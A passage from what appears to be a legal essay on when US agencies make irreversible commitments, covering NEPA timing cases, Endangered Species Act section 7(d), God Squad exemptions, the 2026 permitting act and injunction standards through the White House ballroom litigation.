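This version of the test requires both a loss of control and reasonably predictable effects. It makes sense to excuse an agency from describing wells that nobody expects, but the excuse is least satisfactory where the government knows least about the land, because the effects are hard to foresee when it doesn't know what a company might find.

A government can also plan to sell leases long before it sells any. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Department of the Interior* (2009), environmental groups and an Alaska Native village challenged a five-year program for offshore leasing that included parts of the Beaufort, Bering and Chukchi seas. They argued that the department's impact statement was inadequate. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide their NEPA claims because the program had not yet given any company a right to drill. Federal law divides offshore development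 into stages, and the court concluded that the department would not make an irreversible commitment until it issued leases. Separately, the court sent the program back because the department had made a flawed comparison of how sensitive the coasts were.

The decision is consistent with *Peterson*, in which the same court had identified the sale of the lease as the point of commitment. However, a challenger who must wait for the sale can still stop a bad lease but has missed the best time to argue for a different sea. Officials choose among seas when they write the five-year program, and among tracts within a sea when they hold a sale.

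### A whaling agreement and painted trees

Companies that hold leases can enforce them in court, but some agreements leave an agency legally free to change its mind, even though it has shown no sign of wanting to. The Ninth Circuit considered such an agreement in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000). In March 1996 federal fisheries officials signed an agreement with the Makah, a tribe in Washington State that wanted to resume hunting gray whales, promising to seek it a quota from the International Whaling Commission. The officials began an environmental assessment only in 1997, after opponents complained. They finished it that October, a few days after signing a second agreement with the tribe, and concluded that the hunt would have no significant effects.

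The court decided that the officials had studied the hunt too late. They had already committed themselves by signing the first agreement and working to carry it out, and the judges suspected that the officials had written the assessment to justify the decision. The court ordered a new assessment, under conditions that would ensure an objective evaluation.

This ruling is hard to fit into the test for oil leases. The officials had not given away any whales when they signed. The international commission could have refused the quota, and the United States had withdrawn its first request in 1996 because of opposition. A court that asked only whether the government could still say no might have found no commitment. The *Metcalf* judges also asked whether the officials were still willing to listen. That question is closer to NEPA's purpose, since a study cannot influence people who have already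 decided. It is also harder to answer, because almost every official who proposes something hopes to do it, and a judge cannot easily tell a preference from a closed mind.

Eight years later the same circuit took a narrower view of what counts as a commitment. In *WildWest Institute v. Bull* (2008), the Forest Service had spent roughly $200,000 marking trees in Montana's Bitterroot National Forest before it finished the impact statement on a project to thin them. Opponents argued that the agency would not have spent so much unless it had already decided to cut. The court ruled for the Forest Service because no marked trees had been cut and the agency could still choose another alternative or leave the forest alone, even though it had risked wasting its money.

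Wright had treated research spending on the breeder as a commitment, while the *WildWest* judges did not treat the cost of the paint as one. Both results are plausible given the difference in scale. A program that costs billions can change which option looks best, whereas $200,000 is a small part of what the Forest Service might gain or lose from a large timber project. But the courts also used different tests. Wright was concerned that spending would put pressure on a future decision, while the *WildWest* judges looked at whether any option was still open. Under their test, an agency could spend a great deal on preparations without making an irreversible commitment, as long as it could still abandon them.

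### What happens after the agency discloses

An agency that finishes its statement on time has done most of what these rulings require. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court considered nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that no long-lived waste would escape from a permanent storage site once it was sealed. Nobody had built such a site, and the United States still has none for spent fuel from commercial reactors. The commission acknowledged the uncertainty but judged it too small to affect the licensing of any one plant, and the Court unanimously accepted this. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that NEPA required the commission to consider and disclose the environmental effects, and that judges should be especially deferential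 when an agency makes scientific predictions at the limits of what is known.

The ruling gave agencies wide freedom in how they describe one of the longest-lasting commitments any government has made. The commission could count a possible leak as zero in every licensing decision, provided it had explained that assumption once, in public. It had considered the whole fuel cycle, and some of its other estimates were cautious. But courts defer most to agencies when the science is least certain, and the effects of irreversible acts are often uncertain.

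The Court went further in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, although it expected harm to the local mule deer. The Ninth Circuit required a complete plan for reducing the harm, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The agency had to discuss ways of protecting the deer in its impact statement, but it did not have to adopt any of them. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and that the Forest Service could have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of 15%, 50% or even all of the herd.

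Because Congress dropped the words "are warranted" while drafting NEPA in 1969, an official today can describe the loss of a herd in detail, give no convincing reason for it, and still comply with the act. Another law, such as the Endangered Species Act, may still block the decision.

The statement can still affect what an agency does. An agency that has to publish an estimate of how many deer a project will kill gives its opponents evidence to take to Congress and the newspapers, and some officials will change a plan rather than defend it. No company ever built the resort on Sandy Butte. In the whaling dispute, however, the fisheries service persisted. It wrote a new assessment after *Metcalf* and approved the hunt again in 2001. The Ninth Circuit stopped the hunt a second time, and in 2024, after a full impact statement, the service decided to allow the tribe up to 25 whales over ten years.

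### Deference since 2025

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to interfere even less with agency decisions. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the board should also have studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would lead to. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion gives agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and in how much detail, and allows them to leave out the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. He added that a defect in the statement need not lead a court to cancel the approval.

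In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on the October draft of the permitting act, Bookbinder (2026) reads *Seven County* as ending the study of a project's "indirect effects". That reading seems too broad, because Kavanaugh accepts in his opinion that the effects of the project itself may fall under NEPA even if they appear later or far away, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream.

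The Court did not discuss when an agency commits itself, and it is unclear how far its deference extends to the lease cases. An agency could argue that a well is a separate project from the lease that allows it, because another decision comes in between. That argument is weaker here than it was for the railway, since the railway board had no authority over drilling, while BLM both sells the lease and issues the drilling permit. What a lease entitles its holder to do is also a legal question, on which judges do not normally defer to agencies, though they probably would defer on whether drilling is foreseeable. If so, the ruling may weaken the part of the test about who can still refuse drilling less than the part about whether drilling is likely.

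The timing test has also lost the government-wide rules that supported it. In February 2025, after an order from President Trump, the White House council announced that it was withdrawing its NEPA regulations. The withdrawal took effect that April, and the council confirmed it in January 2026. The withdrawn rules included a ban on commitments that prejudice the choice among alternatives and an instruction to write statements early enough to be of practical use. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the D.C. Circuit had already questioned in 2024 whether the council could issue binding rules at all, and that the December 2026 act gives the council power only to advise. Each agency now follows its own procedures. Judges can still find a deadline in NEPA itself, since a statement that must accompany a proposal has to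 exist before the agency acts on it, but they have less text to rely on than the judges in *Metcalf* and *WildWest* had.

The December 2026 act also wrote the deference of *Seven County* into statute. The National Law Review reports that an agency will have up to 180 days to correct an inadequate statement while the project continues. Bookbinder predicts that agencies will put as little work as possible into their statements, because an inadequate one no longer puts the project at risk. But he admits that the change is smaller than it looks. Judges had already become reluctant to suspend permits over an inadequate statement, because the agency usually reached the same decision again.

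### Permits that later officials cannot revoke

The act also limits an agency's power to take back a project approval. NEPA had not previously addressed whether an agency could revoke an approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. Other laws governed revocations, and a court could overturn an arbitrary one. According to the National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*, the new act generally bars agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing the permits of a privately or locally sponsored project that has all the federal approvals it needs. The ban covers permits in effect on or issued after November 6, 2026.

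There are six exceptions:

- a court orders the action;
- the permit holder commits a serious breach of the permit or the law;
- the holder obtained the permit by fraud or concealment;
- new information shows an immediate, specific and substantial danger, for example to health or the environment;
- the holder asks for the change;
- the agency acts under "any applicable law or regulation".

Read literally, the last exception would leave little of the ban, because agencies nearly always act under some law. Judges will have to decide what Congress meant, and they usually avoid interpretations that make the rest of a provision pointless. An agency that wants to reopen a permit must prove that an exception applies. If it fails, the government pays the permit holder's legal fees and some of the costs of delay. If the agency acted in bad faith, the government also owes 25% to 50% of what the holder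 had spent on development and construction.

The phrase "all the federal approvals it needs" matters for the power-to-refuse test. A company that holds a lease but still lacks a drilling permit does not have all those approvals, so an agency that kept the right to forbid drilling can apparently still use it. The final permit is harder to withdraw than it was before the act. Officials who learned something alarming after a project began could previously try to withdraw its permit and defend their reasons in court, but now they must generally show that the danger is immediate. That exception may not cover a slow and permanent harm, such as contamination that will take thirty years to reach an aquifer, even though a government would want to keep the power to act against such a harm.

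A serious argument for the ban is that investors will not pay for a wind farm if the next president can cancel it halfway through. The Trump administration had revoked permits for offshore wind farms, and CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* describes support from both the clean energy industry and fossil fuel companies. The ban also protects pipelines, and some Democrats criticized it for restricting future administrations. Congress has made the final permit a much firmer commitment, which is a reason to study its effects more carefully beforehand, but the same act reduced the consequences for an agency that fails to do so.

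### Munitions on a beach in Guam

A case before the Supreme Court concerns an agency that is applying for a permit rather than granting one. Since 1982 the Air Force has had a permit to burn and detonate old munitions on Tarague Beach, part of Andersen Air Force Base on Guam. Guam EPA, the territory's environmental agency, administers the permit under the federal hazardous waste law, and the Air Force must apply to renew it every three years. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court To Decide Case That Could Redefine Boundaries*, the Air Force applied again in May 2021 without any NEPA review. Prutehi Guahan, a local conservation group, sued. Its lawyer, David Henkin, said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Guam's battle over beach detonations goes to the Supreme Court* (2026) that the beach lies above the island's only major source of drinking water and that endangered turtles nest there.

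The justices have to decide whether the group can sue at this stage. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, courts can review only "final agency action". The agency must have finished deciding, and its action must have legal consequences. This test is separate from the question of when NEPA requires an impact statement, so an agency could be late with its statement and still not have done anything that a court may review.

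A district judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in February 2025 by two votes to one. The majority thought that the Air Force had already decided how and where to dispose of the munitions when it filed the application, and that any new permit would hold it to the plans it had submitted. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Poised To Opine On Threshold For Administrative Procedure Act Review* recounts that Judge Lawrence VanDyke disagreed because he thought the application changed nothing and was a routine step in a plan the Air Force had followed for decades.

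Under the oil-lease test, the Air Force has a good argument that it has made no commitment. It has not sold anyone a right, it could withdraw its application, and a permit to detonate munitions does not oblige it to detonate any. The majority's reasoning is closer to *Metcalf*, in which officials had settled on a course of action before they studied it. The government also warned that if applying for renewal is enough to permit a lawsuit, opponents could challenge every renewal application a federal agency files.

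The justices must also decide whether the hazardous-waste law already provides a review equivalent to NEPA's. The government argues that Congress wrote a more specific procedure for this kind of permit and that a second study would add little. The Ninth Circuit found important differences, including timing. NEPA requires an agency to consider alternatives before it chooses, whereas Guam EPA begins its review only after the Air Force has chosen the beach and submitted its plan.

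The Supreme Court heard argument in *Department of the Air Force v. Prutehi Guahan* (2025) on October 7, 2026, and had not ruled by December 1, according to its docket. Hawaiʻi Public Radio expects a decision by the summer of 2027. Henkin, who represents the challengers, thought many of the justices were troubled by the government's position, which in his view would mean that no court ever reviewed the missing study. Lyskawa (2026), in *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*, also reported that the Court seemed reluctant to bar the suit, although questions at argument do not reliably predict the result.

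The concern about review is understandable, because if the group must wait until Guam EPA issues the permit, it will face a territorial agency's decision, and NEPA applies only to federal agencies. The December 2026 act may add another obstacle. It gives opponents 150 days to bring a NEPA claim after an authorization becomes public, and an application is not an authorization. Meanwhile, under Guam law, the old permit's conditions stay in force until Guam EPA decides on the new one, so the Air Force can apparently keep using the beach.

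## What may go ahead while the question is still open?

Agencies and companies usually want to keep working on a project while it is being studied, because delay costs them money. In the NEPA cases, judges mostly had to decide when a study must exist. Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act instead governs what agencies and companies may build, buy or sign while a study is under way.

The study is a consultation between a federal agency and the government's wildlife experts. Under section 7(a)(2), the agency must ensure that nothing it carries out, funds or authorizes is likely to jeopardize the survival of a listed species or damage its critical habitat. The service it consults, which is the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service, writes a "biological opinion". If the service expects jeopardy, it suggests any "reasonable and prudent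 alternatives", changes that would let the project go ahead without threatening the species.

In the meantime, the agency and any applicant for its permit "shall not make any irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that has the effect of "foreclosing the formulation or implementation" of such an alternative, according to the official text on GovInfo.

### What the ban covers

The section 7(d) ban binds federal agencies and the people who apply to them for permits or licenses. A farmer who needs no federal permit can plow the same habitat without breaching it, although a separate ban on killing or harming listed animals may apply.

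The section 7(d) ban takes effect when consultation begins. The section gives no end date, but regulations keep the ban in force until the agency has met its duty under section 7(a)(2). A consultation should normally take 90 days. If a company is waiting for a permit, officials need its consent to extend the period to 150 days or more. If the government has only proposed to list a species, the agency must confer with the wildlife experts, but the ban does not apply.

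The ban covers irretrievable commitments as well as irreversible ones, so that wording alone could forbid an act that lost a single season's hay. But the ban applies only when a commitment rules out a safe alternative. An agency may therefore pour concrete that nobody will ever remove if every safe alternative remains available, but it may not take a much smaller step that rules one out.

The word "formulation" matters because nobody knows at the start which alternatives the experts will suggest. An agency therefore can't excuse an early commitment by saying that nobody had yet proposed the alternative it ruled out. But an alternative counts only if it would satisfy section 7(a)(2), so the agency is free to abandon a design that would have wiped out the species.

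### The dam that Congress had in mind

Congress added section 7(d) in November 1978, five months after the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had begun building Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, just upstream, and a few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. The reservoir would have flooded the fish's only known home. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court upheld an order against completing the dam, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost".

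According to Fryer (1979), in *CLF v. Andrus and Oil Drilling on George’s Bank*, Congress responded by keeping the duty to avoid jeopardy, creating a committee that could grant exemptions, and adding section 7(d) so that agencies would discover conflicts before they had spent most of the money. Senator John Culver argued that the earlier an agency recognized a conflict, the easier it would be to redesign the project or give it up.

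Section 7(d) would have been only a partial remedy at Tellico. Its ban could have limited TVA's actions only after consultation about the fish began, and TVA had been building for six years before anyone knew the fish existed.

### A dam with two possible spillways

Suppose a federal agency is building a dam above a stretch of river where an endangered fish lives. The agency has finished its biological assessment, which the act requires before anyone signs a construction contract, and is now consulting the Fish and Wildlife Service. The agency would like a gated spillway in the middle of the dam, but water falling from that height traps gas that can kill fish. A tunnel through the east bank would release the water more gently. The experts have not yet decided whether the gated spillway would jeopardize the fish, but they are confident that the tunnel would not.

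| Early work | Does it rule out the tunnel? | May the agency do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling test holes in both banks | No | Yes |
| Pouring foundations that suit either design | No | Yes, unless moving the dam is a realistic alternative |
| Quarrying away the rock on the east bank | Yes | No |
| Selling the east bank to a housing developer | Yes, unless the agency can buy it back | No |
| Ordering gates, with a right to cancel for a fee | No | Probably |

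The agency can probably pour the foundations, even though they are the most permanent item in the table. The sale has no physical effect, but it is unlawful if it rules out the tunnel. Permission under section 7(d) doesn't excuse harm from the early work itself. If silt from the foundations would smother the fish's eggs, the agency must still address that under the rest of the act.

The order for the gates is harder to judge. Suppose the gated spillway would cost $40 million and the tunnel $50 million. Once the agency has spent $25 million on parts that fit only the gated design, finishing it will cost $15 million, while the tunnel will still cost $50 million. The extra cost of protecting the fish will have risen from $10 million to $35 million, although the rock on the east bank is untouched. The regulations require an alternative to be economically feasible, so at some point the spending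 might itself rule out the tunnel.

### Leases, water and timber

Courts soon had to apply the ban to sales of offshore oil leases. Georges Bank, off Cape Cod, is one of the world's richest fishing grounds. Humpback and right whales also visited it, and the region had between a few tens and a few hundred right whales. Federal marine experts first concluded that selling oil leases there would jeopardize the right whale, then withdrew that opinion because they had too little information. They were still consulting when the Interior Department held the sale in December 1979. Companies leased 63 of the 123 tracts offered, according to the 1983 ruling in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Watt*.

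In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Andrus* (1979), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the lease sale did not breach section 7(d). The judges reasoned that the sale had not ruled out protecting the whales, because the Interior Secretary could still reject any exploration plan that threatened them. This reasoning is close to the power-to-refuse test that the Ninth Circuit later applied to leases on land in *Conner v. Burford*.

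The judges had first written that the Secretary could reject a plan without compensating the company. Fryer recounts that the government's own lawyers wrote to correct them. If the Secretary rejected an exploration plan to protect marine life, the offshore leasing law required the government to pay either what the lease was then worth or what the company had paid and spent minus any revenue, whichever was less. The judges corrected their opinion but kept the result. Fryer thought the sale was the kind of commitment Congress had wanted to prevent, because it made protecting the whales expensive. He also reported that the government would owe nothing if it rejected a later production plan for violating the Endangered Species Act, which weakens his argument, but only for harm that begins after exploration.

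A similar dispute arose over the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska, where the endangered bowhead whale migrates. The trial judge in *North Slope Borough v. Andrus* found that early work such as seismic testing would cost an estimated $157 million. He recognized that agencies might try to use early spending to push a project through, which he called "steamrolling", but he did not think the lease sale broke section 7(d). He reasoned that the research had value in itself and that oil companies were used to taking risks. He still blocked activity on the tracts until the government produced an adequate biological opinion. On appeal in 1980, the D.C. Circuit reversed part of his decision and allowed the Secretary to proceed.

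The Ninth Circuit was stricter about timber and water. In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1994), the Forest Service had adopted long-term plans for two national forests, mostly in Oregon, before the government listed the Snake River chinook salmon as threatened. After the listing, the agency kept selling timber and building roads without consulting on the plans themselves. It argued that section 7(d) let it continue with any project that made no irreversible commitment. The court held that the agency had to consult on the plans because they still governed activity in the forests, and that it could not rely on section 7(d) until it began consulting. The court also treated every timber sale as an irreversible commitment.

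*NRDC v. Houston* (1998) concerned water from Friant Dam in California. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, had renewed irrigation contracts, generally for 40 years, without first completing the required consultation. The Ninth Circuit found a breach of section 7(d) and upheld an order canceling the contracts, even though a clause let the bureau adjust their terms later for environmental reasons. The bureau had promised to deliver water year after year, whereas an oil company needs another approval before it drills. A general right to adjust a contract is weaker than the power to refuse the next step, particularly if the fish need the water promised to farmers.

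### Does momentum count?

The offshore cases left a dispute about whether early spending counts as an irretrievable commitment when it creates pressure to continue but leaves every alternative legally open. Fryer argued that it should, because Congress was reacting to a project that had consumed money until it was almost finished. Judge Wright had described the same kind of pressure in the breeder reactor case. Fryer also thought the *North Slope* trial judge had introduced a reasonableness test that the Supreme Court had rejected in *TVA v. Hill*.

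The opposing argument relies on the text of section 7(d), which does not mention pressure. Money that a company spends at its own risk does not prevent anyone from moving a well or protecting a whale. *TVA v. Hill* also supports this argument. If a court will stop a dam after the government has spent more than $100 million, past spending has no legal weight and an agency gains nothing by hurrying.

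That is persuasive about courts but less so about politicians. In September 1979 Congress exempted Tellico Dam through a spending bill, and TVA filled the reservoir that November. The snail darter survived in places where biologists had moved it and in others where they later found it, and the government took it off the protected list in 2022. A half-built dam has workers and local supporters, and Congress can change the law for them. But a rule against all work that builds momentum for a project would forbid seismic surveys and design work, including work that might reveal a safer alternative. A narrower rule could count spending only when it makes a safe alternative much more expensive, as with the spillway gates.

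### The committee that can grant exemptions

Since 1978 an agency that cannot avoid jeopardy has been able to ask the Endangered Species Committee for an exemption. Its nickname is the "God Squad", because it can allow a project that will drive a species to extinction. Six senior federal officials sit on it, chaired by the Interior Secretary, along with a member from each affected state. An exemption needs at least five votes, and the committee must find that:

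- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternatives;
- its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest;
- it has regional or national significance;
- neither the agency nor the applicant made a commitment that section 7(d) forbids.

The last condition strengthens section 7(d), because an agency cannot qualify for an exemption if it destroys the alternatives and then argues that none are left. The committee must also order measures to reduce the harm, such as breeding the species in captivity or buying habitat.

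| Year | Project | Species | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused | Congress exempted the dam itself |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted, with conditions | The dam went ahead |
| 1992 | 44 timber sales in Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 sales | The government withdrew the request after a lawsuit |
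| 2026 | Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale and others | Granted | Opponents sued |

The Tellico dam was about 95% complete, but the committee unanimously concluded that its benefits would not justify even the cost of finishing it.

The 2026 exemption used a different provision, section 7(j), which had never been used before. Under it, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. On March 31, 2026, the committee voted unanimously to exempt the Gulf's oil and gas industry, in a meeting that lasted about 15 minutes according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the decision covers existing leases and new ones issued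 through 2029. The biological opinion behind the decision assumes that a lease lasts 40 years, so the exemption could still apply in the 2060s.

Scientists estimate that about 51 Rice's whales remain, all in the Gulf. In 2025 the marine fisheries service found that, without precautions, oil and gas work could jeopardize the species, and it set out measures to stop ships from hitting the whales. The companies had been following such measures, so under the ordinary test the committee would have struggled to find that no reasonable alternative existed. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 7(j) does not make clear whether the committee must follow the ordinary procedure.

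Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits made it impossible for energy companies to plan, and he linked the Gulf's output to military readiness during the war with Iran, as Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*. The evidence of an emergency was thin, although a government at war may well need to act faster than a consultation allows. A court had struck down the previous biological opinion in 2024, but the fisheries service issued a new one before that ruling took effect, so the industry never had to operate without one.

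A federal judge refused to stop the committee from meeting, according to Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency*. In June 2026, another ruling dismissed a challenge to the 2025 biological opinion as moot because of the exemption (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The exemption apparently removes the section 7(d) ban too, since that ban begins only with a consultation required by section 7(a)(2).

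### Changes to consultation in 2025 and 2026

For the same reason, any rule that exempts projects from consultation also exempts them from the ban. In November 2025 the two wildlife agencies proposed restoring much of their 2019 consultation regulations. The final rule of July 17, 2026, covered other subjects. It ended automatic protection for newly listed threatened species and gave officials more freedom to leave areas out of critical habitat, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026). The second change may reduce the area where agencies must avoid damaging critical habitat.

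The agencies also repealed their definition of "harm", which had included destroying habitat in ways that kill or injure wildlife. The repeal took effect on September 14, 2026, and 21 state attorneys general are among those challenging it, according to Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of “Harm”*. Federal agencies must still consult about damage to habitat, so section 7(d) still applies to them. It never applied to private landowners who need no federal permit, and under the agencies' new reading these landowners can clear habitat as long as they do not deliberately target the animals in it.

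## When will a court halt a project because the harm cannot be repaired?

The section 7(d) ban takes effect without a court order. Under most other environmental laws, work on a disputed project continues unless a court stops it, and a lawsuit can take years. Opponents therefore often ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that halts the work until the court decides the case. If the damage might happen before the judge can hold a full hearing, they can ask for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts about two weeks. For either order, they have to show "irreparable" harm.

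### Irreparable and irreversible harm

A harm is irreparable if no later judgment could remedy it. *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017), a legal commentary, explains that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that other remedies, usually money, would be inadequate. A harm is irreversible if it cannot be physically undone. The destruction of an ancient burial mound is both irreparable and irreversible, but a harm can be one without the other.

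Harm is irreparable when money can't adequately compensate for it, whether or not it can be reversed. If a contractor digs up a farmer's gravel by mistake, nobody can put the deposit back, but the harm isn't irreparable because gravel has a market price and a court can order the contractor to pay it. If the federal government closes a public park for a summer and then reopens it unchanged, the harm is irreparable but not irreversible. Money is a poor substitute for the lost summer, and people who challenge a federal decision of this kind generally can't claim money anyway.

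In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein argues for connecting irreparable harm with irreversible harm, partly because outsiders sometimes can never know whether a payment has restored what someone lost. A judge cannot look up, for example, what a grove of old trees was worth to the people who walked there. Sunstein also relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which he thinks is implicit in NEPA's emphasis on irreversibility. A preliminary injunction fits that reasoning well because it keeps the choice open, at the cost of delay, until the court's final judgment provides the new information.

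Brooks (2023) reached a similar conclusion about preliminary orders in general. He argues that they differ from other orders because the court will get to reconsider them, so it should weigh the option value of each choice as well as the merits of the case. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a plan to fell a grove is illegal. Waiting for the final judgment will cost $2 million whoever wins, and an illegal felling would do $10 million in harm. Letting the felling go ahead has an expected cost of $4 million, so a judge who wanted to minimize losses would halt it, even though the challengers will probably lose. If the delay cost $5 million, the same judge would refuse.

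The calculation requires putting a value on the grove, which is hard to do when money can't repair the harm. Sunstein's reading could also leave out the visitors to the closed park, unless the judge described their loss narrowly, as the loss of one summer, which is irreversible in the same sense as the lost afternoon of tennis in his example.

### The four-part test

US courts do not use Brooks's calculation. According to *A Mild Winter* (2013), the Supreme Court had three earlier chances to set a clear standard for injunctions in environmental cases and relied on general principles each time. It first endorsed a four-part test for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). A plaintiff must show that:

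1. the plaintiff is likely to win the case;
2. the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors the plaintiff;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

If a court applied the first part strictly, the grove would be left unprotected, because a plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning is not likely to win. Some courts soften this requirement with a sliding scale, on which a strong showing on one part can make up for a weaker showing on another. The second part refers to harm that will happen before the court rules, so damage ten years away is not a reason to stop work today.

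A similar test applies at the end of a case, when a judge who has found a violation decides whether to forbid it permanently. The Supreme Court set out this test in a patent dispute, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). Boudreaux (2025), in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, argues that the Court confused a temporary procedure with a final remedy. Under the older principle, judges favored an injunction whenever money was an inadequate remedy. Making "irreparable injury" a separate requirement makes it harder to stop an environmental violation that a court has already found.

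### The end of the presumption

In the early 1980s the Ninth Circuit presumed that environmental damage was irreparable whenever an agency had failed to study a project properly. A good argument for this was that without a proper study nobody knows what the project will do, and an agency shouldn't benefit from ignorance it caused.

The Supreme Court rejected the presumption of irreparable harm in *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987). Alaska Native villages wanted to stop oil exploration in the Bering Sea because the Interior Secretary had not followed a law that protected hunting and fishing for food. Justice Byron White agreed that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, which is often permanent or long-lasting. If such injury was likely enough, he wrote, the balance of harms would usually favor an injunction. But the exploration was unlikely to reduce the villages'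 food supply, and an injunction would have lost the oil companies about $70 million they had committed to that summer's work. After *Gambell*, a judge could still treat environmental harm as irreparable by nature, but could not presume that it would occur.

Two years later, in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a case about a cargo port on Sears Island, Maine, the First Circuit found a harm that did not depend on predicting effects on wildlife. Judge Stephen Breyer held that an agency that approves a project without proper study puts the environment at risk, because the project becomes harder to stop as it advances. Judge Wright had made the same observation about the breeder reactor to decide when a study was due, and Breyer used it to explain why a late study is a poor remedy.

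Breyer thought this was consistent with *Gambell*. The Alaska law was meant to protect food supplies, which were not in danger, while NEPA is meant to reduce the risk of uninformed choices, and the agency had already made one. He did not restore the presumption of irreparable harm that *Gambell* had rejected, but he required trial judges to weigh the risk from an uninformed choice along with the other factors. Maine dropped the cargo port in 1996.

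*Winter* required challengers to show that irreparable harm is likely. The Navy was training sailors off southern California to find submarines with sonar, which can injure whales and drive them away, and it had not written an impact statement. The Ninth Circuit thought the challengers' legal case was so strong that they needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that standard and ruled that even likely harm to the whales could not outweigh the Navy's need for realistic training. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed to the Navy's own prediction of about 170,000 disturbances to marine mammals. The Navy said it had trained in those waters for forty years without a documented injury to the animals.

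Breyer, by then a justice, repeated his argument from *Marsh* in a partial dissent. The majority neither adopted nor rejected it, so a trial judge may still be able to count a project's momentum as a harm, but can't rely on that harm alone with much confidence.

In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) the Court applied the same approach to permanent injunctions. The Department of Agriculture had approved alfalfa that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, again without an impact statement, and other growers feared that bees would carry its pollen into their fields. The trial judge canceled the approval and banned almost all new planting until the department finished a statement. The Supreme Court lifted the ban by seven votes to one. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that an injunction is not the normal remedy for a NEPA violation and that the growers had to pass the usual four-part test. They could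 not show that harm was likely, because the department might allow planting only in places far from their fields, and they could sue again if it allowed more.

In the paper *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, Gwyn (2011) saw the *Winter* and *Monsanto* decisions as steps toward removing NEPA's only "teeth", its procedural requirements. That view was too pessimistic about the alfalfa growers, who kept most of what they had won because planting was still illegal with the approval canceled. But the permitting act of December 2026 has weakened that protection.

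Under these rulings, challengers must show that harm is likely, even though the best evidence would often be the study the agency failed to write.

### The White House ballroom

Demolition can begin before a court considers the harm, as it did at the White House. The administration announced in July 2025 that it would demolish the East Wing to make room for a ballroom, as the law professor Steve Vladeck recounts in *The Irreparable Harm of Not Building an Unlawful Ballroom*. Demolition began in October. On October 21, the National Trust for Historic Preservation, a congressionally chartered nonprofit, wrote to three federal bodies asking them to stop the demolition and review the plans. Its later complaint says that none replied.

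The Trust sued on December 12. The East Wing had already been demolished by then (Klein, 2026, *Judge lets White House ballroom project continue*), so an injunction could only stop the construction of its replacement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | The government demolishes the East Wing |
| December 12, 2025 | The Trust sues |
| February 26, 2026 | Judge Richard Leon refuses an injunction |
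| March 5 | The Trust asks again, after changing its legal claims |
| March 31 | Leon forbids most construction above ground but suspends his order |
| April 17 | The D.C. Circuit lets work continue during the appeal |
| August 7 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the injunction, two to one |
| August 21 | Chief Justice Roberts suspends it on the day the D.C. Circuit's pause was due to end |
| August 31 | The Supreme Court suspends it for longer, five to four |

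Leon first refused to halt the project because the Trust had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and he ruled that the White House office in charge of the work was not an "agency" under that law. He suggested that the Trust argue instead that the president had exceeded his powers, and when it did, he agreed. Federal law forbids new structures on federal parkland in Washington without express authority from Congress, and Congress had not approved a ballroom. His injunction let the government continue with an underground military installation and any above-ground work that was "strictly necessary" for security.

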